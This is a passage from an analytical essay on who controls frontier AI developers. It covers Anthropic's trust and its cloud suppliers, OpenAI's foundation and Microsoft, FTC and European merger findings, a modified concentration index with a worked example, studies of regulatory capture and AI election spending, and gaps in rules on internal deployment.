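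The trust appears to have the stronger power, because a board majority can normally replace the chief executive. Its appointees have held that majority since April 2026, when Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board. In October, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One of the five trustee seats was empty.

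People who have studied the trust doubt that it is in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the trust really elects a majority of the board and answered "Kinda." There appears to be no public example of the trustees stopping something management wanted to do. This leaves the trust's power untested but doesn't prove that it is weak, because managers may avoid proposals they expect the trustees to reject.

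Technology founders often keep control after their companies list. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Technology companies that have listed with more than one class since 1980 also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This is a reasonable answer to investors worried about returns, but it doesn't help people outside a company work out how to influence a decision about training a model.

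### OpenAI, its foundation and Microsoft

OpenAI began as a non-profit and reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the new for-profit company, and employees and other investors got 47 per cent, as American Bazaar reported. Microsoft got the rest. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 per cent and said it would have been 32.5 per cent without the latest funding rounds. These percentages are now probably too high, because OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 from investors including SoftBank, Amazon and Nvidia, according to the explainer *Who owns the most equity in OpenAI?*

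Pritchard (2026) points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the foundation's, but only the foundation appoints the board. The foundation therefore has similar power to Anthropic's trust, with two important differences. The first is that the foundation's own wealth depends on OpenAI's success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values its holding at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. If the foundation ordered a long delay for safety, it could lose tens of billions of dollars that it hopes to give away. The second is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company when the reorganisation took effect, so the foundation was largely supervising itself.

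Microsoft's influence over OpenAI comes from contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any artificial general intelligence (a system that could match people at most valuable work) once an independent panel had verified it. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing. So it can build products on OpenAI's models without controlling a board seat, but it has lost much of its power to decide where OpenAI trains them.

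State law has made contractual control easier. In 2024 Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, passed a law that allows companies to grant early investors special rights over board decisions. Renta objects that these rights let investors "effectively control boards of directors". An auditor who looked only at shares and board seats would miss these rights.

Microsoft's most famous intervention did not rely on any of these rights. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, on which Microsoft had no seat, used its clear legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to leave with him, and he had his job back five days after the dismissal. Common Wealth goes too far in treating the episode as proof that OpenAI had been a "Microsoft satellite" since 2019, because nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to resign, which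 would have left the board with little to govern. However, their threat was much more credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had access to OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it.

### Living with one's suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus, the final document for buyers of its shares, gives the best public evidence of how a developer depends on suppliers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, takes these figures from it:

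| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Stake at listing, all non-voting | 14.6 per cent | 13.4 per cent |
| Money invested, roughly | $18 billion | $33 billion, including $10 billion at the listing |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on its services | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Competing models | Nova | Gemini |

Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 per cent if they all converted into shares, though a cap on its ownership limits the conversion.

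Anthropic owes Google the minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", which makes it harder to leave even though the contract does not forbid using other suppliers. If Anthropic became unhappy with Google in 2028, it could send new work elsewhere but would have to keep paying Google until 2033.

The cloud companies also handle many of Anthropic's sales. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through their online marketplaces, compared with 11 per cent in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), the marketplaces bill the customers and pass the money on after deducting fees. Anthropic warns that these arrangements show the cloud companies its prices and commercial terms, and that the companies may favour their own computing needs or those of "competitors in which they have invested".

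Amazon and Google cannot outvote anybody at Anthropic, but they could make it very difficult for the company to operate. They could also hurt themselves in the process. Lichtenberg estimates that the two had a paper gain of about $260 billion on their stakes at the listing price, and each expects more than $100 billion in payments. With that much to lose, both suppliers have strong reasons not to carry out a threat, and Anthropic knows it. The filings do not show which side would give in first.

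Anthropic uses many computing suppliers, which reduces what any one of them can demand but not the size of the total bill. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports total computing commitments of $895.4 billion. If that total includes the minimum payments to Amazon and Google, those payments make up about a quarter of it. The commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17 billion. Anthropic must keep growing to pay them, which makes it harder to slow down, whoever has the votes.

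Developers within larger companies have different dependencies. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so DeepMind depends mainly on its parent. Meta and xAI run large data centres of their own and depend more on Nvidia for chips than on outside cloud providers.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The staff report that the FTC published in January 2025 is the nearest thing to an official audit of these relationships. Its legal basis was section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency order a company to answer written questions about its business, management and "relation to other corporations, partnerships, and individuals", even if the agency does not suspect anyone of breaking the law.

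In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet. The orders covered Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. FTC staff asked for the agreements and the reasons behind them, and for evidence of how the deals worked in practice, including decisions about new products, oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings. Auditors examining power in the industry would want much the same material.

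The cloud providers' rights varied from deal to deal. They had large stakes in the developers and a share of some revenue, and the agreements left open the possibility of buying the developers outright. Some providers had rights to be consulted, to influence the developer through board seats, or to receive exclusive or preferential treatment. Developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. In return, developers got discounted computing power, and the two sides might share training data, place engineers in each other's offices, and design chips together.

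The staff also found that cloud providers could see sensitive information, including developers' finances, how they built their models and how customers used their products. The staff warned that a provider might use this to build competing products. They also thought the agreements could make it harder for a developer to change providers, because of exclusivity terms and because software written for one company's chips may not work on another's. When it released the report, the FTC quoted its then chair, Lina Khan, as saying that such partnerships "can create lock-in".

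What the report left out matters as much for an audit:

- The staff grouped or anonymised confidential details, so readers often cannot tell which provider had which right.
- They described what a provider could do. They did not establish that one had used a consultation right or a board seat to change a developer's decision.
- They did not examine Nvidia's relations with developers, or who controls Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind.
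- They stopped collecting information from the companies in September 2024 and did not attempt a full legal or economic analysis.

Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, agreed with parts of the report and dissented from others (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Ferguson became the agency's chairman three days later.

The facts have also changed quickly. The report's figure for Google's investment in Anthropic was $2.55 billion, less than a tenth of what Google has now invested. A one-off audit would be out of date within two years.

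Anthropic's listing documents are more specific than the FTC's report. The FTC could compel companies to answer but had to protect their secrets when it published, whereas securities law required Anthropic to publish such information itself. OpenAI may have to do the same. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a listing in June. But a prospectus exists to protect investors, so it covers what might affect the share price, which is probably not everything a legislator would want to know about who can stop a training run.

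### The same deal under British and European law

European authorities had to decide whether any of these deals counted as a merger, a narrower question than the FTC's. That depended on whether one company controlled another, and the authorities' tests for control differ.

British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, which a minority investor can have. The next is de facto control, where an investor effectively decides policy without owning a majority. The highest is outright legal control. In March 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to investigate.

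The CMA reached different results on Anthropic. In September 2024 it dropped the Amazon case because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined share of the market were too small for merger law to apply. It did not find that Amazon lacked influence over Anthropic. In November it decided that Google did not have material influence over the company.

Under the European Commission's rules, a company controls another if it can exercise decisive influence over it, which is a higher standard than material influence. In June 2024 the Commission's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, although she wanted to look further at the exclusivity terms.

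The British and European conclusions about Microsoft are compatible. At the time, Microsoft seems to have been able to affect OpenAI's policy but not dictate it. Both official findings contradict critics who say that Microsoft ran OpenAI. But a law that applies only to companies with full control would treat Microsoft as an ordinary shareholder, which it plainly was not.

### How concentrated the industry is

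No single figure covers money, computing power and use, and the available ones differ in age and quality.

**Funding.** OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, Anthropic's November listing and the $26 billion private share sale that accompanied the listing raised about $229 billion in total. Common Wealth put the funding of all AI start-ups in 2023 at $27 billion, two-thirds of it from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It also counted the AI companies each investor had backed between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and February 2024, and Google ranked third with 136. This count is weaker evidence of control than the amounts invested, because an investor may have no say in most of the companies it backs.

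**Computing power.** According to Common Wealth, Amazon had 32 to 34 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2023, Microsoft about 22 and Google 11. Ramzanali's 2025 figure of two-thirds for the three together suggests that little had changed. These shares cover all cloud computing, including ordinary websites and company databases. They also leave out the data centres that Meta and xAI run for themselves, so they are only a rough guide to who has the computers for training frontier models.

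The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. The estimate is a year old, and Menlo has an interest in the result because it has invested in Anthropic. The estimate also excludes consumer use of chatbots, where OpenAI was far ahead.

Menlo's market-share figures imply a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of at least 2,770. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But the index is calculated as if companies were independent of each other, which is no longer true here. Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in the private sale.

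### Counting a shared investor

O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, proposed a modified index for markets in which companies have owners in common. Its formula is:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ × (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) / (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Here *s* is a company's market share in per cent, βᵢₖ is investor *i*'s share of the profits of company *k*, and γᵢⱼ is investor *i*'s share of the control over company *j*. The fraction measures how much the people who control company *j* value a dollar of company *k*'s profit relative to a dollar of company *j*'s. When *j* and *k* are the same company, the fraction is 1, and these terms add up to the ordinary index. The remaining terms measure the effect of shared owners.

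Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, have market shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The ordinary index is 40² + 35² + 25² = 3,450. One investor owns 20 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. A's founder owns the other 80 per cent of A, B's founder owns the other 80 per cent of B, and nobody else has an interest in more than one company.

If control is proportional to shares, the investor has 0.2 of the control over A and receives 0.2 of B's profits. The top of the fraction is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because A's founder owns nothing in B. The bottom is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Dividing them gives 0.059, so A treats a dollar of B's profit as worth about six cents of its own. Multiplying by the market shares, 40 × 35 × 0.059, gives about 82. The same calculation for the weight B puts on A's profit adds another 82, for a total of about 165.

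If contracts give the investor half the control of each developer, although it still owns only 20 per cent of each, the top of the fraction becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and the bottom becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A then values a dollar of B's profit at 20 cents, and the index rises by 560.

| Investor's control over A and B | Value to A of a dollar of B's profit | Added to the index | Modified index |
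|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3,450 |
| 20 per cent, as its shares suggest | 6 cents | 165 | 3,615 |
| Half, through contracts | 20 cents | 560 | 4,010 |
| All | $1 | 2,800 | 6,250 |

The last figure is what the ordinary index would be if A and B merged. The investor owns the same 20 per cent in every row, so a regulator with the share register but not the contracts could not tell which row applied.

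Non-voting shares belong in the first row if their holder has no other influence over the developer and does not compete with it. Google does compete with Anthropic, and even without any control over Anthropic, it recovers 13.4 cents of each dollar of profit it loses to Anthropic. Google therefore has slightly less reason to compete for customers. If Google were company C in the example and Anthropic were company A, this would add 0.134 × 25 × 40 = 134.

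Economists dispute the modified index. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) used it to argue that shared investors had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. O'Brien himself has since argued, with Keith Waehrer, that comparing prices with the index cannot show whether shared ownership raises prices, because the index includes market shares, which change along with prices for many other reasons.

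Applying the formula to AI raises further problems. It comes from an economic model in which companies choose how much to produce and then earn a profit, whereas AI developers have often sold at a loss while competing to build the best AI model. Nobody can determine from a contract that a party has, say, half the control, because a veto over the sale of the company might matter a great deal one year and not at all the next. The index is useful for showing that control matters more than the size of a stake, but a regulator would be unwise to use it as grounds for blocking a deal.

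### The objection that competition is fierce

People who work at the leading developers might find talk of concentrated power strange, because a company can lose its lead in a few months. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI had 50 per cent of companies' spending on language models in 2023 and Anthropic had 12 per cent, but that Anthropic was well ahead two years later. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic then had a difficult third quarter in 2026 because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's new one was impressive.

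The Chinese newcomer DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 with a model that came close to the best American ones. It published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computers could run it. Alibaba and other Chinese companies do the same. A customer with its own copy of an open-weight model is safe from what happened to Windsurf, because the developer cannot withdraw the copy.

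This is good evidence that no developer has a secure monopoly and that customers can often switch. Critics should therefore be more careful about saying that a few companies can charge what they like or ignore complaints. The evidence also weakens the first premise of the case for an audit, that a few developers and their backers hold most of the influence over AI, because a developer that abuses its position with customers will lose them.

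But the leader can change without the market becoming much less concentrated. On Menlo's figures, the squared shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added up to about 2,690 in 2023 and 2,770 in 2025. The AI Now Institute noted in 2025 that the list of main companies had hardly changed in two years, although several challengers had looked promising at the start. Microsoft hired the chief executive and much of the staff of one challenger, Inflection, in 2024 and licensed its technology without buying the company. FTC staff list similar deals between Amazon and Adept and between Google and Character.AI.

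Competition also has little bearing on who controls each company. Customers can punish a developer for a bad product, but they learn about a dangerous training run only afterwards, if at all. Six rivals may compete hard while a handful of people at each, a few dozen in total, decide whether to train or release a model. Competition may even make each company less free to be cautious. Open weights let people use and modify a finished model but give them no say over what DeepSeek trains next.

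The backers are in a different position, because Amazon and Nvidia owned part of both OpenAI and Anthropic when customers moved between them in 2026. Nvidia also sells training chips to most of the contenders, and a start-up without its own data centre will probably have to rent from one of the big cloud companies. Better evidence that backers lack control would be a developer that defied one on something important and still got its chips and computing power on the usual terms. The public filings don't show whether that has happened.

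## How developers influence the rules

AI companies all have a stake in the laws that govern them, and some spend heavily to influence those laws. Critics also claim that this influence leaves the public with worse rules, but that is much harder to show than the spending.

### What counts as capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence producing a policy that goes against the public interest. Both conditions are necessary, so the definition excludes bad laws that legislators wrote without any help from companies and good laws that a company persuaded them to pass. It covers weak or missing rules as well as strict ones that shut out competitors.

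Lobbying is only an attempt to influence policy, and charities and trade unions do it too. Expert advice is harder to tell apart from capture because both can come from the same people at the same meeting. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials gave Congress "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited their employer. Comparing such advice with that of experts who have nothing to gain is a partial check.

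A fuller test requires both that the rule would have been different without the industry's influence and that the different rule would have been better for the public. The first condition has the same problem as Dahl's definition of power, which is that no one can observe what would have happened without the influence. The second depends on what the public interest is, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

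California's SB 1047 shows how hard the test is to apply. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that a coalition including Meta and IBM asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill on the grounds that it was too broad and might stifle innovation. Many companies make the same argument, but Newsom may have believed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want developers regulated, also think that rules on models are badly aimed. An investigator would need the governor's correspondence to answer the first half of the test, and would still have to judge whether California would be better off with the bill to answer the second.

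Influence is easier to trace when a rule goes through successive drafts. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had several drafts, and companies took part in the drafting. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) write in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the drafters weakened the code at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. An investigator could compare each change with the requests that came before it. A change that one company wanted and everybody else opposed would be good evidence of influence, but it would not show that the change caused harm.

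### How companies reach policymakers

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

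| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that rules would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials' wish to be close to a famous chief executive |
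| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |

Agenda-setting is close to the kind of power Bachrach and Baratz described. One expert said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. Another thought that police and military uses of AI went largely unnoticed because attention was on generated text and images.

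Even so, most of the experts did not think that American AI policy was already captured. The sample was small and not random, and the experts judged which channels mattered without measuring their effects. The interviews are also nearly three years old. Only four experts named donations as an important channel, and more of them probably would today.

Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss examples, and the team drew on those discussions and earlier research to list 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The researchers then read 100 articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters. Those from Reuters were published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the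 final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

They found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, such as playing down risks, and evasion of the law, such as ignoring privacy or copyright rules. About half of the articles also contained an argument that seemed to justify the companies' conduct. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 per cent of all articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 per cent, followed by appeals to the national interest, and then to competitiveness in 12 per cent.

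Birhane and colleagues state that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The count can't support that conclusion. Some of the mechanisms, such as hyping a technology or complaining about unfair rules, will turn up in almost any article that quotes a company. Others, such as breaking a privacy law, are serious but are not capture on the two-part test, because the company has not changed the law. It would be capture if regulators let the violation go unpunished because of the company's influence, but the articles would have to show that this happened.

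The numbers also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from their own collection and 3 per cent of those from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately. At first, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on.

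For an audit, the individual cases are more useful than the total. The articles described ten people who moved between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four cases, an official had a stake in a company while in office. An auditor can check these stakes against financial disclosures without first deciding what the public interest is.

### Evidence and expertise

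Developers know more about their models than any regulator does. Well-funded companies can send an agency so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called "information capture". US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version, which leaves a public record that anyone can check for information capture.

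Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. The model missed between a tenth and a fifth of the citations in a sample the researchers had labelled by hand.

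Businesses cited relatively few sources in their comments to agencies, which suggests they were not overwhelming the agencies with technical evidence. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses also did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 organisations, of which 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

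Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This counts against one version of the critics' argument, but the result is narrow. A developer can describe its own test results at length without citing anything, and the researchers did not examine the contents of the cited websites, which could include a company's technical reports. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, so firms may be leaving the legal argument to them.

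The researchers also could not test whether the comments changed any rules, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. A company with private access to officials might reasonably put little effort into its public comments. The researchers' thin evidence is therefore consistent with companies having either little influence or a lot of influence outside the public comment process.

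Yew and Judge argue that safety research can turn regulators away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and that public effort should go into maturing it. A year later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047 that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies had policies that relied on such evaluations to decide what precautions a model needed. According to Yew and Judge, the companies present the tests as rigorous enough for self-regulation but too immature for law.

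Yew and Judge make similar points about open-source models and automated alignment. Companies have argued that open-source models deserve exemptions because they help innovation, and Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software out of the AI Act. The final Act exempts it, except for high-risk and certain other uses. Automated alignment, which trains a model to behave as intended with less human feedback, can make human oversight look unnecessary and make it less clear who is liable when something goes wrong. Yew and Judge argue that a technique can make AI safer and still serve as a reason to avoid regulation, and they do not claim that any of these techniques fail to do so.

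This is plausible, but a company's convenient argument is not enough to establish it. A test can be good enough to guide a careful company and still too unreliable to write into a statute. University researchers had their own reasons to want Google's exemption, so its inclusion in the Act does not prove that Google got it included. The argument that the science is immature would look like a pretext if companies kept making it however much the science improved. Anthropic, at least, has stopped using it to delay binding rules. By autumn 2026, according to Pielemeier and colleagues, the company wanted a new agency that could test frontier models and block the release of dangerous ones.

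### Money in elections

Lobbying on AI grew quickly even before most of the current bills existed. Wei and colleagues cite an analysis by Public Citizen, an advocacy group, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023 and that industry had hired 85 per cent of them. These figures count every lobbyist equally, however little time they spent on AI, and don't measure what the lobbying achieved.

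The election money is more recent. Most of it goes through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

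The spending came from two rival networks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Anthropic helps fund Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. By late June, groups on the safety side had spent nearly $28 million and groups on the other side $22 million, so some of the industry's money was going towards stronger rules.

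The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Rogelberg puts safety-side groups' spending for him at $19 million, and Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's warning that the attacks would deter other legislators from trying to regulate the industry.

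Bores lost on 23 June. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gave an unofficial count of 39 per cent for Lasher and 35 per cent for Bores, with 94 per cent of the ballot scanners reporting. The result was a doubtful victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had been the favourite and also benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores and told both sides that he would not take his cues from them.

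The industry also did badly in the general election. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost. Even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

However, counting winners may be the wrong way to judge the spending. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks are partly sending a signal to other politicians. Anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry can expect to become a target, while Public First promises support to those who do. The $8 million spent against one candidate was cheap if it persuaded fifty legislators not to sponsor a bill. Leading the Future also spent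 about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, which makes more sense as a way to gain goodwill than to change who wins.

A researcher could test whether the signal works by comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsor before and after June 2026. If it works, sponsorship should fall more among legislators who face close races than among those in safe seats. If the two groups behave alike, Bores's warning was probably too pessimistic. Lasher's promise is one early sign that it was, although he made it on the night he won a heavily Democratic district.

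### Companies that disagree

Pielemeier and colleagues describe how far the leading developers disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release, which is a serious problem for the claim that they write the rules together. Anthropic says a government should have that power. OpenAI wants to strengthen the existing federal testing centre but doesn't address whether it should be able to stop a release. Google would have developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. Meta rejects any review before release and argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. No law could satisfy all four, so at least one of these powerful companies is likely not to get the rules it wants.

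Rival developers can still share interests. None of the positions in that comparison would limit who may own a developer or how much it may depend on one cloud provider. This omission could be agenda-setting of the kind that worried most of the experts in 2024. It could also mean very little, since Pielemeier and colleagues chose the topics and the companies were mostly responding to fears about dangerous models. The premise would be much stronger if an audit found that officials had drafted ownership limits and dropped them after several companies objected in private.

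The industry also seems to do worse when voters are paying attention. In the general election, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Far fewer people follow the drafting of a technical standard or the negotiation of a voluntary agreement such as the White House accord of September 2026, and companies have the staff to attend every meeting. Election losses are therefore only weak evidence that developers lack influence over the details of a rule.

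### Who gains from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it keeps newcomers out. His argument applies to AI to some extent. If a law required every developer to spend $20 million a year on audits and paperwork, Anthropic would take in that much in less than three hours at its third-quarter rate of revenue. A start-up with yearly revenue of $40 million would spend half its revenue on them. Some competitors have already opposed the leading companies' calls for rules.

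Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had the opposite worry, that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a newcomer already needs a billion dollars for a training run. Another interviewee, the former congressional staffer, described a middle course in which large companies ask lawmakers to write their existing practices into law, so that they avoid further compliance costs while their competitors have to catch up.

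Motives don't separate these two accounts, because a self-interested company could support a rule or oppose it. But the accounts do lead to different expectations about what the companies ask for and what happens afterwards:

| Evidence | If regulation protects the leaders | If resisting regulation protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they want covered | Small developers as well as themselves | As few of their own models as possible |
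| What the rule would cost them | Little, because they already comply | A lot, for example through delayed releases |
| Private lobbying | Matches their public support | Weakens bills that they praise in public |
| Share prices when a bill fails | The leaders' fall | The leaders' rise |
| After a law passes | Fewer newcomers reach the frontier | The leaders change how they train or release models |

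The older evidence mostly fits the right-hand column. Wei and colleagues report that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public. Their interviewees also described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing threshold for advanced models, so that the strictest duties would apply to fewer models.

The recent calls for strict limits are harder to explain as resistance. An agency that could block a release might cost Anthropic far more than $20 million, especially if a competitor's model came out first. But it could also protect the leaders if their models were already on sale while a newcomer waited for approval. Share prices may soon help show whether strict limits hurt or protect the leaders, because Anthropic is now a public company and investors will react within minutes when a bill passes or fails. However, most potential newcomers are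 private, so they have no public share prices to compare with Anthropic's.

The details of a bill may be better evidence of why a company supports it. Duties that applied only to the five to ten largest developers would not raise a start-up's costs until it grew large enough to join them. It would be hard to accuse a leading company of seeking either kind of protection if it supported such a bill and did not try to weaken it in private. If its support depended on extending the same paperwork to every small developer, Stigler's explanation would be much more plausible.

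## Why rules on products can miss the developer

The details of a bill also determine when a company's duties begin. Under safety laws for ordinary goods, they usually begin at the sale, which suits a company that makes a product, sells it and moves on. But a frontier developer makes some of its most important decisions long before a sale, and may use its best model for months without selling it to anyone.

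### How product law works

Product law assumes that a manufacturer designs a product, such as a kettle, and sells it before it can hurt the public. The main duties start at the sale because that is when the danger reaches the public, and they fall on the manufacturer because it controls the design. A faulty prototype in the workshop endangers only the staff, whom workplace law already protects.

The EU's AI Act grew out of this tradition. It ties duties to two events, "placing on the market" and "putting into service" (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*). Early drafts dealt only with end uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. The final Act also regulates companies that supply general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many tasks, but those companies' duties still depend largely on the same two events.

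Unlike ordinary consumer products, an AI model can do valuable or dangerous work before anyone buys it, including helping to build its successor. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only inside the company that built it. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. In-house versions can also be more dangerous than the ones on sale. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that they often lack the training that makes a public chatbot refuse harmful requests, and that they may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

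A law that applies only once a product is sold will miss several of a developer's decisions, including what to train and how to use its models in-house. California and New York now have laws that apply as soon as a developer begins training a large enough model, but neither law restricts what the developer may train.

A developer can also choose whom to supply. Those laws would not have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. A developer must publish the "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use, but it can refuse a particular customer without telling the public.

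Both states make large developers describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models, but their rules do not mention training methods, research secrets that a rival could use to build a similar model. Kwon and Casper add that competition discourages good security, because measures such as cutting development computers off from the internet cost money and slow research.

### Three gaps in four sets of rules

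Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat internal deployment. The first is the EU Act together with its voluntary code of practice, which explains how suppliers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. The others are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 to have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems. Kwon and Casper found that all four have an unclear scope, rely on occasional checks of systems that change constantly, and give regulators too little information.

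Several of these rules have moved on since the paper appeared in January 2026:

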